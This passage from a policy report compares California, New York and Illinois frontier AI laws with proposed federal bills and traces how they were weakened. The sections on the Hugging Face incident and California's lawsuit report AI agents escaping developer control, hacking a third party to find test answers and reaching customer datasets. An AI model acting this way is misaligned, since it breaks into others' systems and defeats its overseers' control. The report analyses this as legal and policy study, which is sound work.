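California has taken a different approach to outside checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, says these organizations will assess safety risks, which would go further than an Illinois audit, but it calls the framework voluntary. Newsom also signed a companion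 bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

The three laws may affect users everywhere in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine calls their combined effect a de facto national standard, since developers operate the same models in these states as in the rest of the country. That standard would end if Congress or the courts displaced the state laws.

### How large are the penalties?

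California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. New York caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois does the same, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties.

A developer with a yearly revenue of $50 billion, a realistic figure for the biggest AI start-ups in late 2026, would earn $1 million in less than 11 minutes.

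| | Maximum | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, per later violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% |

California would need to prove 1,500 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to match the highest EU fine for this company. The gap is much smaller for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue: California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of its revenue, and the EU's 3% cap is $15 million. The gap widens with size because only the EU's cap rises with revenue.

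SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer failed to run a promised test on four models, the state could presumably claim four violations. It is less clear whether a failure that lasted 100 days would count as one violation or 100.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that tighter security during training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A developer that cared only about money would often find it cheaper to pay a $1 million fine under SB 53 than to delay a major model by a week. But developers also care about their reputation, and a lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents, so the law probably deters them more than the size of the fine suggests. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General restrict or recall a model, a power the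 European Commission has under the AI Act.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. CEO Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

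*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

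There are separate disagreements about what the framework says and about the facts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. On the facts, OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

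If Calvin's reading is correct, good faith might not clear OpenAI, because SB 53's exception for good-faith statements does not cover a failure to follow a framework. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No court has yet decided how to read an ambiguous sentence in a safety framework. If courts accept the developer's own reading whenever the wording allows it, developers will have a reason to write vaguely.

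### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents running on experimental models hacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

This incident seems close to what SB 53 was written for, since a frontier developer lost control of its models and they carried out a cyberattack. Yet it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico's reporting as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody was killed or injured, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The state could try to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but it would also have to show that they did so in a way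 that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Calvin welcomed the proposal but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of supporting SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was being debated. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find them harder to afford, but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

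California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the same grounds. Both laws could apply to any business. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs of the complaint mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

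The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards when it tested its most capable models, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled these tests. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint further accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would be the kind of failure that SB 53 penalises.

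According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 53 would have been little help to the state here, since it entitles officials to reports and summaries but not to a developer's full internal records.

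OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, which gives his claim some support. Pusateri said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions, and that it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. His response does not settle whether OpenAI misled the public before the attack, which is central to the state's case.

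The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, pay back any money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. The state can also seek fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company, but the state must persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance to obtain one.

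## Why is there no US federal law on frontier AI safety?

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety mainly because Congress cannot agree on how one should affect state laws. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want a single national standard to replace those laws. Many Democrats and safety groups will not give up the state laws in exchange for weaker federal rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so either party can block the other's version. Meanwhile, presidents have acted through executive orders, which their successors can cancel.

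### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only if an existing law gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence.

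The order required the Commerce Department to use this power on companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The order is no longer in force, but according to CSIS, its threshold inspired the compute thresholds in the later state bills.

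If the developer in the earlier example had run its uplift study in 2024, it would have had to share the results with the government. But the order set no limit on acceptable uplift and gave no agency the power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended too, because no final regulation had made it permanent. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could issue a similar order if the Act is still in force.

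### What CAISI can and cannot compel

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies.

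CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If one of them refused to hand over a model, CAISI could not demand access, impose a fine or delay the launch. A developer could also release a model that CAISI had found dangerous. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a government review of models before release, but the order Trump issued in June made the scheme voluntary.

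Other parts of the government have stronger powers. On 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. Export controls can restrict who uses a frontier model, but they do not require its developer to test it or write a safety framework. LawAI, a legal research group, argued soon afterwards that the "Fable incident" showed the need for a legally sound and democratically legitimate way to handle such risks.

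### From the moratorium to the courts

In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had written any rules of its own. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium covered most state rules on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the bill.

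That vote overstates the opposition to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders later tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 then created the AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify those laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

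The order cannot void a state statute by itself. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, but an executive order alone does not, as the law firm Manatt points out in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must refer a state law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Until then, companies must obey the state law.

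To win such a case, the government has to show that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A conflict is hard to show for frontier safety because Congress has passed no law on the subject. Manatt calls the administration's constitutional theories "fragile or untested in application". One theory is that state AI rules violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, and Manatt lists SB 53 among the possible targets.

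SB 53 does not dictate what a model may say, so the government would probably have to argue that requiring companies to publish a safety framework is itself compelled speech. That argument has some chance of succeeding, since a federal appeals court found in 2024 that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. But a safety framework contains more factual information about a company's own product, which courts give states more freedom to require.

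The federal government's first challenge to a state AI law since the order seems to be against Colorado's, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). xAI sued over the law, which targets algorithmic discrimination, on 9 April 2026, and the government joined the case later that month. The Justice Department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such provisions, so a victory in Colorado would do little to help the government challenge them. It does not appear to have sued over any of the three.

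### The two House bills

Congress can do what the executive order cannot. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it.

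The table compares the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the draft with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; hire licensed outside assessors | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; report incidents within 72 hours; have a yearly audit; for the largest developers, hire licensed outside assessors |
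| Enforcer | Federal and state attorneys general, with CAISI receiving incident reports | Federal attorney general and the state attorneys general who opt in, with a new Commerce under secretary writing the rules |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
| Effect on state law | Displaces laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Displaces state duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

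The June draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act instead gives the under secretary the central role.

Its duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish basic facts about new models. The framework and audit duties apply to companies that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period also need the outside assessors. A well-funded start-up with few sales escapes most of SB 53 but could face most of the federal duties once its revenue passed $50 million.

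The FRONTIER Act would close several gaps in the state laws. The under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer decide alone how vague to make them. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. The bill also specifies how to count a violation that continues over time. For one lasting 100 days, the maximum fine would be $100 million, or 0.2% of the $50 billion yearly revenue of the company in the earlier comparison.

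The outside assessors would have a wider task than Illinois's auditors, who check compliance. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the developer in the example tolerated too much biological uplift, an assessor could recommend a stricter limit. The developer would have to explain how it will respond. The bill itself would not require it to follow the recommendation, but the Commerce Department could require corrective action through its rules.

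If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its training, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Anyone who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Neither the state laws nor CAISI's agreements provide anything similar.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly protect developers from improvised interventions, although the government might still use export controls on other grounds.

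### The Senate's two approaches

Senators have been working on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a "duty of care"). It would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a simpler bill on 29 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those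 posing an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill and there is no count of how many senators support it. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

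Testing has some support in both parties. On the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory national security tests before release.

### Would one national law be better?

Supporters of federal preemption argue that 50 sets of state rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress call AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks cross state lines and that a law both parties helped to draft is more likely to survive a change of government.

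The patchwork of frontier safety laws is still small, because a developer that follows the strictest version of each duty will mostly satisfy all three state laws. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI law as a whole, since states have introduced hundreds of bills. It would become stronger for frontier safety if more states passed frontier laws that differed in substance.

**Competition with China.** Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and many opponents of regulation fear that safety rules would slow American companies down. The effect depends on the rule. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents costs a company with billions in revenue very little. Warner's requirement of 45 days of access before release could be a greater burden, because leading developers now release new models every few months, but a developer could reduce the delay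 by giving the board access while preparing the launch. The China argument is therefore stronger against Warner's bill than against SB 53 or the duties it shares with the FRONTIER Act.

**Freezing weak rules.** Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the "floor" of state legislation into a federal "ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not add stronger ones while Congress debated a fix. LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws and somewhat strengthened federal powers.

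The sponsors narrowed the list of state rules that the FRONTIER Act would displace, but they also removed the three-year limit. The under secretary would have to review the minimum framework requirements every year, so the rules could become stricter without a new Act of Congress. They could also stay weak if an administration that disliked regulation appointed the under secretary.

The bill's compute threshold is a more serious problem, because the under secretary may raise it but not lower it. If a better training method produced a dangerous model with half the threshold of 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to it. States could not apply their own catastrophic risk rules either, because the bill preempts such rules for AI models of any size.

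**Losing state protections.** ARI also objects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill gives developers a year before they need a federal safety framework. If SB 53 lapsed when the bill became law, no US law would require a published framework during that year.

Employees might lose protection too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the FRONTIER Act lets the public report incidents but omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. The commentary also says the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would displace. California's whistleblower rules might still survive in court, because the preemption clause covers only disclosure by developers, audits and incident reporting.

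Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also enforce the Act's duties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The June draft served as the basis for the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

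In the Senate, Cruz had been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold reported in late September that the talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and Cruz said any committee work would have to wait for the session after the November elections. Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

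Unlike the FRONTIER Act, House plans from November would keep stronger state laws in force. This would remove the risk of federal law limiting how strict states can be, but it would also leave different rules in different states, which is hard to reconcile with what Cruz and the White House want.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats' midterm victory will probably strengthen supporters of state laws in the new Congress, but Trump can veto any bill that leaves those laws intact. He has shown little interest in binding rules. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, according to Roll Call, Trump and AI executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves,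 Trump said it was "because they're outstanding people."

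## How were the obligations weakened during negotiation?

The frontier AI laws of California and New York are weaker than the earlier bills they were based on. Both states cut the maximum fines and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. California also dropped mandatory audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The EU kept its binding duties on frontier developers despite pressure from three large governments, but abandoned a separate liability law. A few changes made the rules stricter, and in 2026 Illinois adopted an audit requirement much like the one California had dropped.

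### SB 1047 before the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version, which DLA Piper (2024) summarised, required developers to be able to switch off a model until they could make a "positive safety determination", a conclusion that the model had no hazardous capability, with a margin for error and allowing for later modifications. If a developer could not reach that conclusion, a senior officer had to certify the company's compliance with the law every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

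The bill became stricter on audits while Wiener was softening other parts of it. Amendments in June 2024 added yearly independent audits from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final text moved the start date up to 2026.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, the best record of who asked for what, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The bill let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose safety plan did not provide "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted the state to check only that developers published a plan, carried it out and told the truth about it, unless a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

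Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which rules would work. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, and the company still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered. A state agency with no experience building frontier models, it argued, could easily make worse mistakes and lock the industry into poor practices.

This is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into law in 2024. It is a weaker argument for some of Anthropic's other requests, which would simply have reduced its own obligations. For example, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that a short deadline would distract responders. It also wanted to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules, which it said could cover anyone "from data labelers to food vendors".

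Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Under the amended bill, the state could fine a developer only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. False statements to the state would no longer count as perjury.

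To protect open-source developers, one change exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune an existing model, and no agency could lower that figure. Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training began, because they might not know then which tests they would need. Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for the open-source community, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

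The August version also added duties for developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and for auditors to follow binding state rules. It kept the 72-hour deadline, the protection of contractors, and the Attorney General's power to ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the bill "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's proposal and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

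Other opponents were less satisfied. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. OpenAI also opposed the bill and argued that Congress should set such rules.

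### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting (excerpted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the setting was risky. He then commissioned a group of experts to propose evidence-based rules.

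SB 53 did little to meet Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models, and its $500 million revenue test leaves more developers lightly regulated than SB 1047 would have. It did more to meet his request for evidence, since it mostly requires companies to disclose information that regulators can learn from.

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably argue that only a narrower bill could have become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the August concessions, then signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. The legislature was a smaller obstacle. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0.

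### SB 53 grew stronger before it grew weaker

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after Newsom's experts published their report. The table shows how California's main provisions changed. The July 2025 column includes the amendments that Wiener and the Assembly committee agreed on that month.

| | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
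|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | No rule |
| Fines before harm occurs | Yes | Only for an imminent threat | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
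| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53 is stricter than the vetoed SB 1047 in one respect. California can fine a developer for not publishing its safety framework even if nobody is in danger, which the August version of SB 1047 did not allow. But SB 53 lets the developer decide what the framework requires. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harm, and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. If the developer in the earlier example had found that its model gave substantial help with biological weapons, releasing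 it could have been illegal under SB 1047, whatever the developer's own framework said.

In July 2025 the Assembly committee pushed for a stronger bill. In its analysis, the committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam, and argued that only outside auditors could make disclosure trustworthy. Newsom's experts had also recommended third-party assessment. Wiener agreed to yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 because few qualified auditors existed.

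These auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. They would also have pointed out any passage too vague to check, which would have discouraged developers from writing vague plans.

The September amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Companies would send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The committee's September analysis says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" but does not identify who asked for each change.

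In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and warned that the disclosures could help criminals or foreign adversaries. Their objections may explain some of the changes, but probably not all, because they also opposed the revenue test, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model. According to the July analysis, the earlier revenue test of $100 million came from a proposal by Anthropic.

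The signed law is much easier on the worst conduct than the July amendments were, but possibly harsher on small mistakes. Under the amendments, only a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once could be fined $10 million. An accidental paperwork violation that put nobody at serious risk carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it without paying anything. The signed law caps the fine for any violation at $1 million, with the amount depending on severity.

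The maximum fine is much lower than it would have been under SB 1047. That bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. For a model trained with $1 billion worth, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

The narrower whistleblower rules exclude some of the people most likely to notice a problem. The July version would have protected an outside tester hired to check a model for biological risks. The committee notes that the signed law protects neither outside testers nor auditors.

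### What the narrower definition of an incident changed

The change with the clearest practical effect was to the definition of a reportable event. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, the escape of its weights, and the critical failure of a safety control.

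The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The September amendments removed the threshold trigger and limited the other two to cases that led to death or injury.

The Hugging Face attack ten months later appears to fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's agents did something no user had asked for, after the company's controls had failed. Under SB 1047's definition, California could have argued that OpenAI had 72 hours to report the attack. OpenAI might have replied that the attack did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, but the state would at least have had a plausible case.

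### Did Anthropic get the law it wanted?

SB 53 resembles the system that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Developers write and publish their own plans, and before any harm occurs the state mainly enforces honesty and compliance with those plans. SB 53 also includes several changes that Wiener had refused to make in 2024, such as the 15-day deadline and the removal of contractors. It omits another rule Anthropic had opposed, which would have required cloud companies to check customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model.

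The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's lobbying caused these changes. Newsom's experts also favoured disclosure, and other companies wanted light rules. SB 53 omits a central part of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made developers share liability for catastrophes that defects in their safety plans helped cause.

Without that part, the system has the weakness Anthropic described in its letter to Newsom. Anthropic warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53's fines do not solve this, because a developer that promises very little can easily keep its promises. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in 2025, praising it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

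The argument that rules are premature also becomes weaker with time. In August 2024 Anthropic thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The earliest point in that range was August 2026. Developers and regulators now have far more experience with safety frameworks than when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although the science of measuring catastrophic risk is still young.

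### New York moved towards California's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it in December. The table draws on two comparisons by Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* covers the June version, and an updated comparison covers the amended law.

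| | June 2025 version | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Illegal | No specific ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or certain events showing an increased risk of it | The same four kinds as SB 53 |
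| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes |

The release ban was the most important loss because it was the only provision in the June version that could have stopped a dangerous launch. Under that version, the developer in the earlier example could have broken the law by releasing its model even after publishing an accurate account of the model's biological risks. Under the amended law, it can generally release the model if it follows its framework and reports truthfully.

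But the ban would have been hard to enforce. Harm from a weapon that a terrorist made with a model's help would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Before a release, the state would have had to show an unreasonable risk of such harm, using tests that the developer had probably designed.

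The new revenue test benefits well-funded start-ups. Suppose a company spent $2 billion on computing to train a frontier model but had only $50 million in revenue last year. The June version would have imposed all the duties on it, while the amended law requires little more than basic reports on new models and on incidents. The argument that small firms need protection is weak here, because a company that can spend billions on computing can afford to write a safety plan. The amendments also dropped a clause covering some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a frontier model.

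Some of the amendments strengthened the Act. Large developers must now write a more detailed framework and file ownership information with the state, and the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to about 50.

Hochul's amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53, which reduced the risk of conflicting rules for companies operating in both states (Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). California's concessions therefore also shaped New York's law, because New York used as its model the text that Wiener had narrowed to satisfy opponents in Sacramento.

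The industry also applied political pressure. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor in the State Assembly, who was running for Congress. The campaign shows that some investors strongly opposed such laws, but not that Hochul changed the Act because of them.

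### How the EU kept binding duties

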